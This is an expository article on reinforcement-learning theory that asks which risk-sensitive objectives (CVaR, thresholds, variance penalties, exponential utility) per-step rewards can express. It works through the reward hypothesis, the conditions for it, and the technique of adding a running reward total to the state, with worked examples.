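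It is also of little use to most designers, who turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know the best policy. And it doesn't cover policies that need memory. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1 as its second reward. Its objective is the mean return minus a multiple of the variance. If that multiple is above 2, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the return is always 1. For any per-step reward, some memoryless policy maximises the expected sum, so no such reward can make this plan the only optimal one.

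### Picking out the acceptable policies

Abel and colleagues consider a designer who sorts the deterministic memoryless policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Under their strict standard for expressing this division, a reward must make the acceptable policies tie for the highest expected return. Under a looser standard, it must give every acceptable policy a higher expected return than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies' returns may differ.

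Some objectives meet the looser standard but not the stricter one. Suppose the agent passes through two states and chooses action 1 or 2 in each, and only choosing action 2 both times is unacceptable. If the three acceptable policies tie, switching from action 1 to action 2 doesn't change the total reward in either state, so the unacceptable policy ties with them too. A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 meets the looser standard because it ranks the unacceptable policy last.

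For other sets of policies, no per-step reward meets either standard. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way. A per-step reward for a move in one square is the same regardless of what the agent does in the others, so it cannot reward consistency between squares. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* shows that several rewards used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For instance, if the agent must use each of two actions once, one reward can count uses of action 1 and another can count uses of action 2, and a policy is acceptable if it averages at least 1 on both.

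Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. The failures are therefore not isolated cases, but people's goals are not random sets of policies, so the shares are little guide to how often a real designer would run into the problem.

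For a known finite environment, a computer can settle the matter. Because each policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, the designer's requirements become linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy them or shows that none exist, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. (If the rewards must come from a finite list of values, the problem becomes NP-hard.)

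Abel and colleagues tried this on a small grid with a goal, a fire, and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they chose a direction that could not lead into it and relied on slips to make progress. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, quickly found one of these policies under the computed reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. So per-step rewards can produce a very cautious agent when the cautious action depends only on the agent's position.

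*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the impossibility result as the claim that every finite environment has a set of policies that no reward can pick out. This is stronger than the original theorem, and it is false because, with one state and two actions, each possible set has a reward that picks it out.

### Ranking all policies

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, they argue, so the reward must correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find. This is a good reason to want more from a reward than the right optimal policy, but it doesn't justify requiring a perfect ranking, since training never compares most policies.

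Whether a reward expresses an objective depends on which policies are compared. Suppose the aim in the two-payment game is a return of at least 3. The more often a memoryless policy chooses the safe action, the more likely it is to succeed, so a reward of 1 for that action ranks all memoryless policies correctly. The reward fails only when the comparison includes policies with memory.

Several richer ways of stating objectives can express every ranking that per-step rewards can. Subramani and colleagues prove this for expected utilities of the return, expected functions of several returns, and scores that can depend on the whole trajectory in any way. Each can express everything the one before it can.

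### One environment or all of them

Skalse and Abate's theorem about reward transformations covers all sequences of states and actions, including ones that a particular environment makes impossible. They point out an exception themselves. In a tree-shaped environment, only one route leads to each state, and the agent earns nothing more once it reaches the end of a branch. The state therefore reveals the whole history, and *any* transformation f of the return is possible. At each step, the designer pays

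f(return after the step) − f(return before the step).

These differences add up to f(G) − f(0). With discounting, the designer also divides each payment by γᵗ to cancel the discount.

The two-payment game becomes a tree if the agent enters room A after a payment of 0 and room B after a payment of 2. For the square-root objective, the reward for the safe action is then √1 − √0 = 1 in room A but only √3 − √2 ≈ 0.32 in room B.

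Skalse and Abate reply that writing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning. They add that the reward would not produce the same behaviour in other environments. For example, with a target of 3, the designer could give a reward of 1 for playing safe in room B. If someone then adds a door that lets the agent reach room B after a payment of 0, the agent can collect this reward with a total of only 1.

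How much the designer needs to know depends on what the states show. If the states are only rooms, someone has to work out which route leads to which room. The designer needs only f and a subtraction if the state displays the amount collected so far, and the same formula works in any environment that displays that amount. A designer who trains an agent for one fixed simulator also may not mind that the reward is useless elsewhere. The reply is therefore weaker than it first appears, but the case against per-step rewards doesn't depend on it. In the original game, the designer can know every probability and still fail, because both payments lead to the same state.

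Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all, even when the task involves no concern for risk. Skalse and Abate find the same for instructions about what is possible, such as "always be *able* to return to the start". On a known map, the designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise the rest, but would need a new list for each new map.

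### The five conditions

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. If it is true, and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly what the hypothesis assumes. They start from a designer's preferences between options, where an option is a probability distribution over finite histories of observations and actions. Their theorem has five conditions:

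- *Completeness.* For any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence.* Mixing the same third option into A and B, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
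- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity hold exactly when the designer's preferences follow the average of some utility u over whole histories. The condition on time then lets u split into steps. For a step t and any two futures A and B, it amounts to

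u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

If γ(t) = 1, a designer who faces an even chance of A or B doesn't care whether the extra step comes before A or before B. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five conditions hold if and only if the designer's ranking of all options matches the ranking given by some per-step reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step.

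### Which condition each objective breaks

Any objective that gives each return distribution a number is complete and transitive. The other conditions separate the objectives as follows.

| Objective | Broken condition |
|---|---|
| Mean return | none |
| Exponential utility, no negative payments | none |
| Square root, threshold | time |
| CVaR at ½, mean minus a multiple of variance | independence |
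| Median, worst case | independence and continuity |
| No negative return, then the highest mean | independence and continuity |

*Expected utilities* are linear in the return distribution, so they satisfy independence and continuity however curved f is. Most of them violate the condition on time, under which an earlier step can only multiply a preference by a factor between 0 and 1, which may weaken the preference but cannot reverse it. In the two-payment game, adding a payment of 2 before the two actions reverses which one is better, both for a target of 3 and for the square root.

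Exponential utility satisfies the condition when rewards are nonnegative, because a first reward of x multiplies every later difference in expected utility by the same factor, exp(−λx). A negative reward would make this factor greater than 1, which the condition rules out. The earlier result that no per-step reward expresses exponential utility still holds, because it assumed a discount that could not vary with x.

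*CVaR* breaks independence, as the two-payment game has already shown. In a simpler case at τ = ½, a sure 1 ties with an even chance of 1 or 9. Both score 1, because the worst half of the gamble consists entirely of ones. Now mix each half-and-half with a sure 5:

- The sure 1 becomes an even chance of 1 or 5. The worst half is still all ones, so the score is 1.
- The gamble becomes 1 with probability ¼, 5 with probability ½ and 9 with probability ¼. The worst half is now half ones and half fives, so the score is 3.

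The same addition to both options has broken the tie.

CVaR also needs memory, but for a different reason than the square root does. Adding the same certain payment to two futures raises the CVaR of both by the same amount, so it never changes which one is better. If we consider only the second choice in the two-payment game, at τ = ½ the safe action has a CVaR of 1 and the risky one has a CVaR of 0, whatever the first payment was. Yet the best plan from the start takes the risky action after a first payment of 0. This is because CVaR is calculated over all branches of the game together, so the outcomes in one branch affect which outcomes count as the worst half.

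Quantiles and the worst case also violate continuity. A sure 1 ranks between a sure 0 and a sure 2, but the median of a lottery between 0 and 2 is always 0 or 2, and so is its worst case, so no such lottery is exactly as good as a sure 1.

The rule that *no negative return is acceptable* breaks independence. A sure 1 is acceptable and a sure −1 is not, but if the designer mixes the same chance of −1 into both, neither is acceptable and they tie. If the rule only sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable, it satisfies continuity as worded above, because any option that ranks between two others must tie with one of them. Ávila Pires and colleagues say that the rule breaks continuity too, which is true once the designer also prefers a higher mean among the acceptable options. A sure 2 is then better than a sure 1, which is better than a sure −1, but no lottery between 2 and −1 is exactly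 as good as the sure 1. Any lottery that gives −1 some chance, however small, is unacceptable, and without that chance it is just a sure 2. Someone who refuses to accept any risk of catastrophe, whatever the benefit, has preferences like this.

### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

Defenders of the hypothesis can answer many counterexamples by adding information to the state. Bowling and colleagues show that if preferences satisfy every condition except the one on time, a reward that may depend on the whole history can always express them. The reward at each step is the change in u, as in the tree. They concede that computing this reward may require a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent or designer may not have. They also dismiss one type of counterexample from Abel and colleagues, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. These policies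 produce identical histories, so there is no reason for a goal about outcomes to distinguish them.

Critics object that a richer state only moves the goal from the reward into the state. Suppose a delivery robot should make at least ten deliveries a day. Someone has to decide that the state will count deliveries, what counts as one, and when the count restarts. The reward is then almost automatic, because the state already contains most of the goal. Ávila Pires and colleagues acknowledge this extra work in a footnote, which says that the designer has to design the stock as well as the states, actions and rewards. The critics seem right that, for anyone building the robot, this work is part of specifying the goal, though their objection hardly refutes the hypothesis as a mathematical claim.

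*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises a different objection, that a per-step reward forces the goal to satisfy all five conditions when even completeness is sometimes too much to ask. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice cannot be compared, but a reward has to put them on one scale. The paper recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals. It also says that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives. Independence does rule out CVaR, but not the square root or a threshold.

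Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward as a notation whose meaning is a preference between policies. On this view, a reward of 7 means nothing until someone specifies how rewards combine into a value and how values relate to preferences. They classify risk-sensitive objectives as more expressive than per-step rewards, but distributional reinforcement learning as no more expressive, because in its usual form it estimates the whole return distribution but still ranks policies by the mean.

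Adding information to the state doesn't make every objective expressible as a reward. Bowling and colleagues are too optimistic in proposing this remedy for their variance example, where they blame the failure on the condition on time. If the state records the first payment, the best plan becomes memoryless, and some reward does make it optimal. But subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean also violates independence, which requires tied options to stay tied when each is mixed in the same way with a third. With a multiple of 4, a sure 0 ties with an even chance of 0 or ½, but after each is mixed half-and-half with a sure ½, the scores are 0 and 3/16. No reward can therefore rank all policies by this objective, or by CVaR, however much the state records. Even if the reward depends on the entire past, each history still has a total, and a policy's value is the average of those totals,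 which is always an expected utility.

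## Exponential utility, the exception that needs no memory

As the coin example showed, no sum of per-step rewards can express exponential utility, −exp(−λG), yet a memoryless policy always maximises it in tasks of fixed length. Some per-step reward makes that policy optimal, but a designer can write the reward only after finding the policy. Exponential utility is practical because the designer can find the policy by solving a version of the Bellman equation.

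### The exponential Bellman equation

Suppose the agent has collected x so far, and Y is the random sum of the rewards to come. Because the exponential turns sums into products,

E[−exp(−λ(x + Y))] = exp(−λx) · E[−exp(−λY)].

The factor exp(−λx) is positive and the same for every action, so past rewards drop out of the choice.

The same step gives a recursion. Let Wₜ(s, a) be the highest expected utility of the rewards still to come, counted from zero, if the agent takes action a in state s at time t. With R for the next reward and S′ for the next state,

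Wₜ(s, a) = E[exp(−λR) · max_a′ Wₜ₊₁(S′, a′) | s, a],

and W is −1 after the last step, because −exp(0) = −1. This recursion goes back to Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, who used it for tasks of fixed length and developed a separate method for endless ones.

Utilities are hard to read, so it helps to convert them into *certainty equivalents*. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount with the same utility, here V = −(1/λ) · log(−W), which is the entropic risk measure. In these units the recursion is

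Vₜ(s, a) = −(1/λ) · log E[exp(−λ(R + max_a′ Vₜ₊₁(S′, a′))) | s, a],

and as λ shrinks to 0 it turns into the ordinary Bellman equation. Howard and Matheson's starting point, according to the reading notes *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024), was an assumption about certainty equivalents, the "delta property": adding the same amount to every prize in a lottery raises its certainty equivalent by that amount. Only linear and exponential utilities have this property.

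When no reward is negative, exponential utility meets Bowling and colleagues' five conditions, so a per-step reward with a varying discount can express it. That reward is easy to find. The utility 1 − exp(−λG) ranks policies in the same way as −exp(−λG), and

1 − exp(−λ(x + y)) = [1 − exp(−λx)] + exp(−λx) · [1 − exp(−λy)].

This is an ordinary sum of rewards in which a payment of x earns 1 − exp(−λx) and then discounts everything later by exp(−λx).

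### Exponential utility in the two-payment game

For the second payment alone, the safe action has an expected utility of −exp(−λ) and the risky action has −(0.6 + 0.4 exp(−3λ)). At λ = 0.5, these are −0.607 and −0.689. A first payment of 2 multiplies both by exp(−1), giving −0.223 and −0.254, so the safe action is still better.

The two actions tie when 0.4z³ − z + 0.6 = 0, where z = exp(−λ). The only positive solutions are z = 1, which gives λ = 0, and z = (√7 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.823, which gives λ ≈ 0.195.

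| λ | Certainty equivalent of safe | Certainty equivalent of risky | What the agent does | P(G ≥ 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1.20 | always risky | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.09 | always risky | 0.4 |
| 0.195 | 1 | 1.00 | indifferent | anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.74 | always safe | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | always safe | 0.5 |

The plan "safe after 2, risky after 0" reaches 3 with probability 0.7, but no value of λ makes it the unique optimum. Raising λ moves the agent from one constant plan to the other, as raising the penalty did. So in this game, exponential utility doesn't help a designer whose aim depends on what the agent has already collected.

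Choosing λ is also awkward. For a normally distributed return with mean μ and variance σ², the certainty equivalent is μ − λσ²/2. (Marthe and colleagues use the opposite sign for λ and print μ + λσ², without the factor of ½.) For other distributions, the formula is a fair approximation when λ is small. The risky action has mean 1.2 and variance 2.16, so the formula gives a tie at λ ≈ 0.185, close to the true value of 0.195.

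The formula also shows that λ depends on the units. A designer who doubles all the rewards has to halve λ to keep the same behaviour. A λ that is too large for the rewards can make the agent value very different prizes almost equally, because a fair coin flip between nothing and a prize is never worth more than (log 2)/λ, however big the prize. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) describe an agent on a grid choosing which target to walk to. At λ = 0.5, a target that gives 40 or nothing and a more distant one that gives 70 or nothing both have a certainty equivalent of 1.39, although their discounted means are 16 and 17.9.

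### Why other objectives fail

Backward recursion might fail for other objectives only because it passes back a single number. Marthe and colleagues analyse a procedure that passes back a whole distribution instead. For each state and action, it stores the distribution of the return still to come. In each state, it then picks the action whose distribution scores best and passes that distribution back to the previous step.

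Marthe and colleagues prove a theorem about tasks of fixed length without discounting. It covers objectives that change only slightly when the return distribution changes slightly. Dynamic programming on the original state can find the best result in every such task only if the objective ranks distributions the same way as the mean or some exponential utility, which may be risk-seeking. Storing whole distributions therefore doesn't increase the range of objectives that can be optimised exactly on the original state. It does help in evaluating a given policy, and Marthe and colleagues also prove error bounds for that evaluation.

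The procedure can fail in two ways, and the proof uses both. One occurs in a version of the two-payment game where the first payment is always 2 and the objective is E[√G]. The procedure compares only the second payments and picks safe, although risky is slightly better once the first payment is counted. It therefore misses the best plan, even though that plan needs no memory. To rule this out, an objective must have the *translation* property, which means that adding the same amount to two options never reverses their order.

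CVaR has that property but lacks *independence*, the von Neumann and Morgenstern axiom, which the procedure also needs. The procedure chooses the action in each state separately, but under CVaR the best action in a state can depend on what happens in other branches.

For continuous objectives, independence leaves only expected utilities E[f(G)]. Translation then determines the shape of f:

1. For any amount h, let φ(h) be the sure amount that is as good as a fair coin between 0 and h, so that f(φ(h)) = ½f(0) + ½f(h).
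2. By translation, the two stay equally good when both grow by any x, so f(x + φ(h)) = ½f(x) + ½f(x + h).
3. Differentiating twice with respect to h and setting h = 0 gives f″(x) = k · f′(x), where k = 4φ″(0) does not depend on x.

If k is 0, f is a straight line; otherwise it is an exponential. Economists measure absolute risk aversion by −f″/f′, so the derivation implies that absolute risk aversion must be the same at every level of wealth. Some researchers have proposed giving AI systems this attitude to risk.

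The continuity condition isn't needed to rule out quantiles and thresholds. Both are discontinuous, but quantiles also violate independence and thresholds also violate translation. The worst case is an extra exception, because it is discontinuous but backward recursion can still optimise it by assuming the worst possible outcome at each step. Under the worst case, mixing can turn a preference into a tie, but it never reverses a preference or breaks a tie. The worst case is also the limit of the exponential certainty equivalent as λ grows without bound.

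### Discounting makes the caution fade

With a discount factor γ, the rewards to come enter the return as γY, and

exp(−λ(x + γY)) = exp(−λx) · exp(−(λγ)Y).

With a discount factor γ, past rewards still drop out, but the agent's risk aversion changes from λ to λγ after one step, and to λγᵗ after t steps. The best policy therefore has to track the time step, but not past rewards. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) credits this observation to Jaquette, whose *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) combined exponential utility with a preference for earlier rewards.

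Suppose an agent with λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 chooses between safe and risky at every step, forever. Its effective risk aversion is 0.215 at the ninth choice and 0.194 at the tenth, and the two actions are equally good at 0.195. So it chooses safe nine times and risky every time after that.

*RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) traces the effect to the dependence on units. Scaling a gamble by c changes choices in the same way as multiplying λ by c, and discounting scales down every later gamble. This is reasonable for an investor to whom later money is worth less. But many designers discount only to keep training stable, and they are unlikely to want an agent that becomes bolder the longer it runs.

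The policy does not have to depend on the time step forever. Zhang and colleagues compute policies that vary only in the first N steps, where N grows with the logarithm of the required precision. Moghimi and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth utilities in general: the agent can follow the risk-sensitive plan up to some horizon and maximise the mean from then on. The switch must come later when the options are closer in value. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) gives an example with two policies whose discounted means converge as the discount factor approaches ½. The level of risk aversion below which the agent can safely act as if risk-neutral then shrinks to zero, so the agent's risk aversion can matter for a very long time even as it fades.

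*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) changes the problem to finding the best policy among those that ignore the time step. It relies on a fixed-point equation. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the solution of such an equation can rank these policies differently from the true exponential utility, though it is a usable substitute in certain tasks.

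Another way is to apply the entropic risk measure again at each step with the same λ, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Some optimal policy then does not depend on the time step, and its risk aversion does not fade. This nested measure equals the static one when there is no discounting, but with discounting the two differ and the objective no longer scores the return distribution.

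### Tasks that end by themselves

Without discounting, an optimal policy also doesn't need to track the time step. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) study tasks with no fixed length in which every policy eventually reaches an end state. They prove that a stationary policy maximises exponential utility whenever the best achievable value is finite.

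A discount factor of 0.9 gives the same mean return as a 10% chance of ending at each step, and people often treat the two as equivalent. Su and colleagues show that they are not equivalent for a risk-averse agent. In their example, each step has a reward of −0.2. With discounting, the total is −2 for certain, so λ makes no difference. With random ending, the total is −2 on average, but its certainty equivalent is −2.91 at λ = 0.3 and −6.06 at λ = 0.5. When λ is above about 0.53, the certainty equivalent is minus infinity, because the disutility of long episodes grows faster than their probability falls.

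*Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) adapts Q-learning to such tasks, so the agent can learn from experience without knowing the probabilities. Ordinary Q-learning corrects an estimate in proportion to the surprise z, which is the new estimate from the latest step minus the current one. This version makes the correction proportional to 1 − exp(−λz) instead. At λ = 1, a surprise of −2 changes the estimate about seven times as much as a surprise of +2. The algorithm stops if z leaves a preset range, which suggests that λ is too high for the value to be finite, although this can also happen by chance.

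### Standing in for other objectives

Exponential utility also limits how likely a bad return can be. For any λ > 0 and any level T,

P(G ≤ T) ≤ exp(λT) · E[exp(−λG)],

because exp(λ(T − G)) is at least 1 whenever G ≤ T and positive otherwise. A designer can therefore solve the exponential problem for many values of λ and keep the policy with the lowest bound. The same idea gives the *entropic value-at-risk* (EVaR), which at level α is the maximum over λ of the certainty equivalent plus (log α)/λ. It never exceeds CVaR at the same level, and unlike λ, α does not depend on the units.

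Su and colleagues apply EVaR to a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68 and stops on reaching a capital of 7 or going broke. At α = 0.2 the gambler quits at once. At α = 0.4 it bets 1 at a time but quits if its capital falls to 1, and at α = 0.9 it bets more and sometimes loses everything. The policy can respond to past winnings without memory because the capital is the state.

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) computes the optimal policies for the whole range of λ. There are finitely many, since small changes in λ usually leave the best policy unchanged. The designer then scores each policy on the objective that matters and keeps the best. In the two-payment game, the only candidates are the two constant plans. The best of them scores 0.5 for a target of 3, where 0.7 is possible, and 1.0 for CVaR at ½, where 1.2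 is possible.

The main test is a shop that restocks over ten steps under random demand. The method produced 20 policies. The table gives the probability, in episodes per million, that total profit is at most a given fraction of the best achievable mean.

| Policy | 25% of the mean | 33% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 111 | 424 | 5,730 |
| Nested threshold measure | 1,540 | 8,370 | 1,000,000 |
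| Best of the exponential policies | 12.6 | 84 | 3,260 |
| Optimum, with memory | 0.63 | 8.2 | 785 |

At the lowest level, the best exponential policy cuts the risk nearly ninefold compared with maximising the mean, but the optimal policy's risk is another 20 times lower. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues explain that this gap arises because the shop's profit varies a lot at every step, so two episodes in the same state can be at very different distances from the threshold. They find that the gap can almost vanish in tasks where rewards are rare. They had to add the profit so far to the state to compute the optimum in the last row.

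## Adding the running total to the state

The shop's best policy depends on its profit so far, so an agent can follow that policy only if the state includes this figure. A designer can add a running total to the state of any task. Ávila Pires and colleagues call it the *stock* and define it as the sum of the rewards so far plus a starting value that the designer chooses. From here on, *payments* are the task's original rewards, and *rewards* are the new numbers that the agent trains on. Without discounting, a payment of r changes the stock from c to c + r.

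In fixed-length tasks without discounting, adding the running total to the state is enough to express any expected utility of the total reward as an expected sum of per-step rewards, even if the utility function f is nonlinear or discontinuous.

### Paying for the change in utility

The new reward for each step is the change in utility that the payment causes:

reward = f(c + r) − f(c).

Let c₀ be the starting stock and cₙ the stock at the end of the episode. The rewards then add up to

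[f(c₁) − f(c₀)] + [f(c₂) − f(c₁)] + … + [f(cₙ) − f(cₙ₋₁)] = f(cₙ) − f(c₀),

because every term in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. The final stock is c₀ + G, and f(c₀) is the same for every policy. The expected sum of the new rewards therefore ranks policies exactly as E[f(c₀ + G)] does.

The same formula worked in tree-shaped environments, where the state reveals the whole history. When the state includes the stock, the agent needs only that one number from the history. The earlier impossibility arguments no longer apply. The additivity argument assumed that the reward for the second payment, y, could not depend on the first payment, x. Now that reward can depend on x, and it equals f(x + y) − f(x). In the coin example, "repeat" and "switch" tied under every per-step reward because they had the same visit frequencies.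 With the stock in the state, the frequencies differ because after a first payment of 1, "repeat" takes action a and "switch" takes action b.

Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, prove the result for tasks of fixed length, using costs that the agent should keep low. Their proof covers all policies, including randomized ones and those that use the entire history. They also show that some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the state, the time step and the stock.

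Ávila Pires and colleagues point out that Keramati and Gutkin arrived at the same reward in 2011 in a model of hunger and similar drives. There, f is minus the distance between an animal's internal state and its ideal state. The reward for eating is the amount by which food reduces that distance, so the same meal gives a large reward to a hungry animal and none to a full one.

### The threshold in the two-payment game

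Suppose the designer wants a return of at least 3. The stock starts at −3, and f is 1 when the stock is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The agent then earns a reward of 1 when the stock reaches zero and nothing at any other step.

After the first payment, the stock is −3 or −1. Neither value has reached zero, so the first payment earns no reward. The rewards for the second step are as follows.

| First payment | Stock before the choice | Expected reward of safe | Expected reward of risky |
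|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The agent therefore takes the risk at −3 and plays safe at −1. Each first payment has probability ½, so the probability of reaching 3 is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 1 = 0.7, the highest achievable. The agent finds this plan by ordinary backward recursion or any standard learning algorithm, with no special treatment of risk.

For the square root, the stock c starts at 0, and the agent receives √(c + r) − √c at each step instead of r. It then learns "risky after 2, safe after 0", which has the highest E[√G] of the four plans.

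If the original rewards can be negative, the stock may reach zero and later fall below it again, in which case the formula gives a reward of −1. A designer who gives the reward of 1 but leaves out the −1 trains the agent to reach the target at some point, rather than to finish at or above it.

### One agent for many targets

The backward solution assigns an action to each value of the stock, so it works for every target, and the designer selects a target by setting the starting stock. In the last step of the game, for example, the agent should play safe if it is short by at most 1 and take the risk if it is short by more than 1 and at most 3. Otherwise, both actions are equally good.

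| Target | Starting stock | After a 0 | After a 2 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | safe | either | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | risky | either | 0.7 |
| 3 | −3 | risky | safe | 0.7 |
| 4 | −4 | either | risky | 0.2 |
| 5 | −5 | either | risky | 0.2 |

Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of an agent that should collect a particular number of apples. With f(c) = −|c| and a reward of 1 per apple, the best policy collects three apples from a starting stock of −3 and two from a starting stock of −2. Without the stock, the designer would need a separate reward, and might have to train a separate agent, for each number of apples. They also showed that the idea works beyond small examples by training one neural agent to aim for different scores in the video game Pong.

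The table says "either" because, with a target of 4, a first payment of 0 makes success impossible, and the agent then has no reason to prefer one action to another. This is harmless in the game, but a delivery robot that can no longer meet its daily quota might stop delivering or drive recklessly without losing any reward. The fault lies in the threshold objective, not the stock, and choosing f(c) = min(c, 0) removes it. That utility penalises the *size* of the shortfall, so a smaller miss is always better than a larger one.

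### Discounting

The idea goes back at least to the economist David Kreps. *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, I* considers maximising expected utility when utility can be any function of the whole sequence of states. In the sequel, *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, II*, Kreps (1977) studied when memoryless strategies are optimal for such problems. According to Ávila Pires and colleagues, an example in the sequel outlines a statistic like the stock for tasks without discounting.

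Bäuerle and Ott introduced the discounted version in 2011 in order to maximise CVaR, which also requires a search for the right starting stock. With a discount factor γ, a payment of r changes the stock from c to

c′ = (c + r)/γ.

Dividing by γ expresses the stock in the units of the next step. Suppose γ = 0.9, the stock is −3 and the agent receives 2. It is still short by 1, but a payment at the next step counts for only 0.9 as much, so the agent needs 1.11 from that step to make up the difference. The new stock is −1/0.9 ≈ −1.11. In general, if Gₜ is the discounted return from step t onwards,

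cₜ + Gₜ = (c₀ + G)/γᵗ.

So the agent can influence the final outcome, c₀ + G, by controlling cₜ + Gₜ. However, these totals differ by a factor of γᵗ. The designer cares about f(c₀ + G), but the agent sees the rescaled total and cannot determine the factor unless the state includes the time step.

Theorem 20 of Ávila Pires and colleagues says when this does no harm. A new discount factor α must exist such that

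f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0) for every c.

This means that shrinking every total by γ only shrinks and shifts the utilities, which leaves all rankings unchanged. The agent can then train on the reward

αf(c′) − f(c) + (1 − α)f(0),

with later rewards discounted by α. Applying the condition to c′ shows that this reward is just f(c + r) − f(c), the same as without discounting. What changes is the discount factor. For the squared distance from a target, for example, γ = 0.9 requires α = 0.81, and a designer who leaves the discount factor at 0.9 is training the agent on a different objective.

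To see why the rewards add up correctly, multiply the reward at each step t by αᵗ and sum over n steps. The terms telescope to

αⁿf(cₙ) + (1 − αⁿ)f(0) − f(c₀).

Applying the condition n times turns the first two terms into f(γⁿcₙ), where γⁿcₙ is the starting stock c₀ plus the discounted rewards so far. At the end of the episode, the sum is therefore f(c₀ + G) − f(c₀).

The theorem also requires α < 1 whenever γ < 1. In endless tasks, f must be Lipschitz, meaning its slope stays below some fixed limit. In tasks of fixed length, the average size of the rewards must stay bounded. Here is how the condition applies to some common utilities, assuming bounded rewards.

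| Utility f(x) | α | Fixed length | Endless |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (mean return) | γ | works | works |
| min(x, 0) (shortfall) | γ | works | works |
| −\|x\| (distance from target) | γ | works | works |
| −x² (squared distance) | γ² | works | no guarantee |
| 1 if x ≥ 0, else 0 (threshold) | 1 | works | no guarantee |
| −exp(−λx) (exponential) | none | fails | fails |

The threshold needs α = 1, which the theorem rules out when γ is below 1. The construction still works in tasks of fixed length, because dividing by γ never changes whether the stock is negative. But the jump has to be at zero, so a designer who wants a return of 3 must start the stock at −3, as in the game. If the stock started at 0 and the jump were at 3, dividing by γ could move the stock across the jump.

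Threshold objectives are harder to optimize in tasks with no time limit. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe a task in which the agent can either wait, for no reward, or collect a reward of 1 and end the task. The objective is a return above zero. Discounting shrinks the reward the longer the agent waits, but never to zero, so waiting one more step never lowers the chance of success. A planning method that looks one step ahead can therefore choose to wait every time and never collect the reward.

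The exponential is the only curved utility that needs no stock when rewards are not discounted. As the previous section explained, discounting makes its risk aversion change with the time step. The stock alone is then not enough, because the agent cannot infer the time step from it.

By the converse of Theorem 20, no reward that depends on the stock can replace an objective that is not an expected utility or that fails the scaling condition. The proof shows that the ranking produced by any such reward satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and a fixed-discount version of Bowling and colleagues' condition on time. This excludes CVaR and variance even when the state includes the stock. But the converse concerns rewards that must work in every environment with the same discount factor throughout, and it does not rule out adding the time step to the state as well.

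Bäuerle and Rieder did something close to this in 2014. According to Ávila Pires and colleagues, they tracked the discounted sum of rewards so far and the current weight γᵗ, and optimised expected utility for any continuous, increasing f. With both numbers in the state, the agent can calculate how much a new reward adds to the total in the original units. If x is the discounted sum so far and r is the new reward, replacing r with f(x + γᵗr) − f(x), with no further discounting, gives a sum that telescopes for every f, including the exponential.

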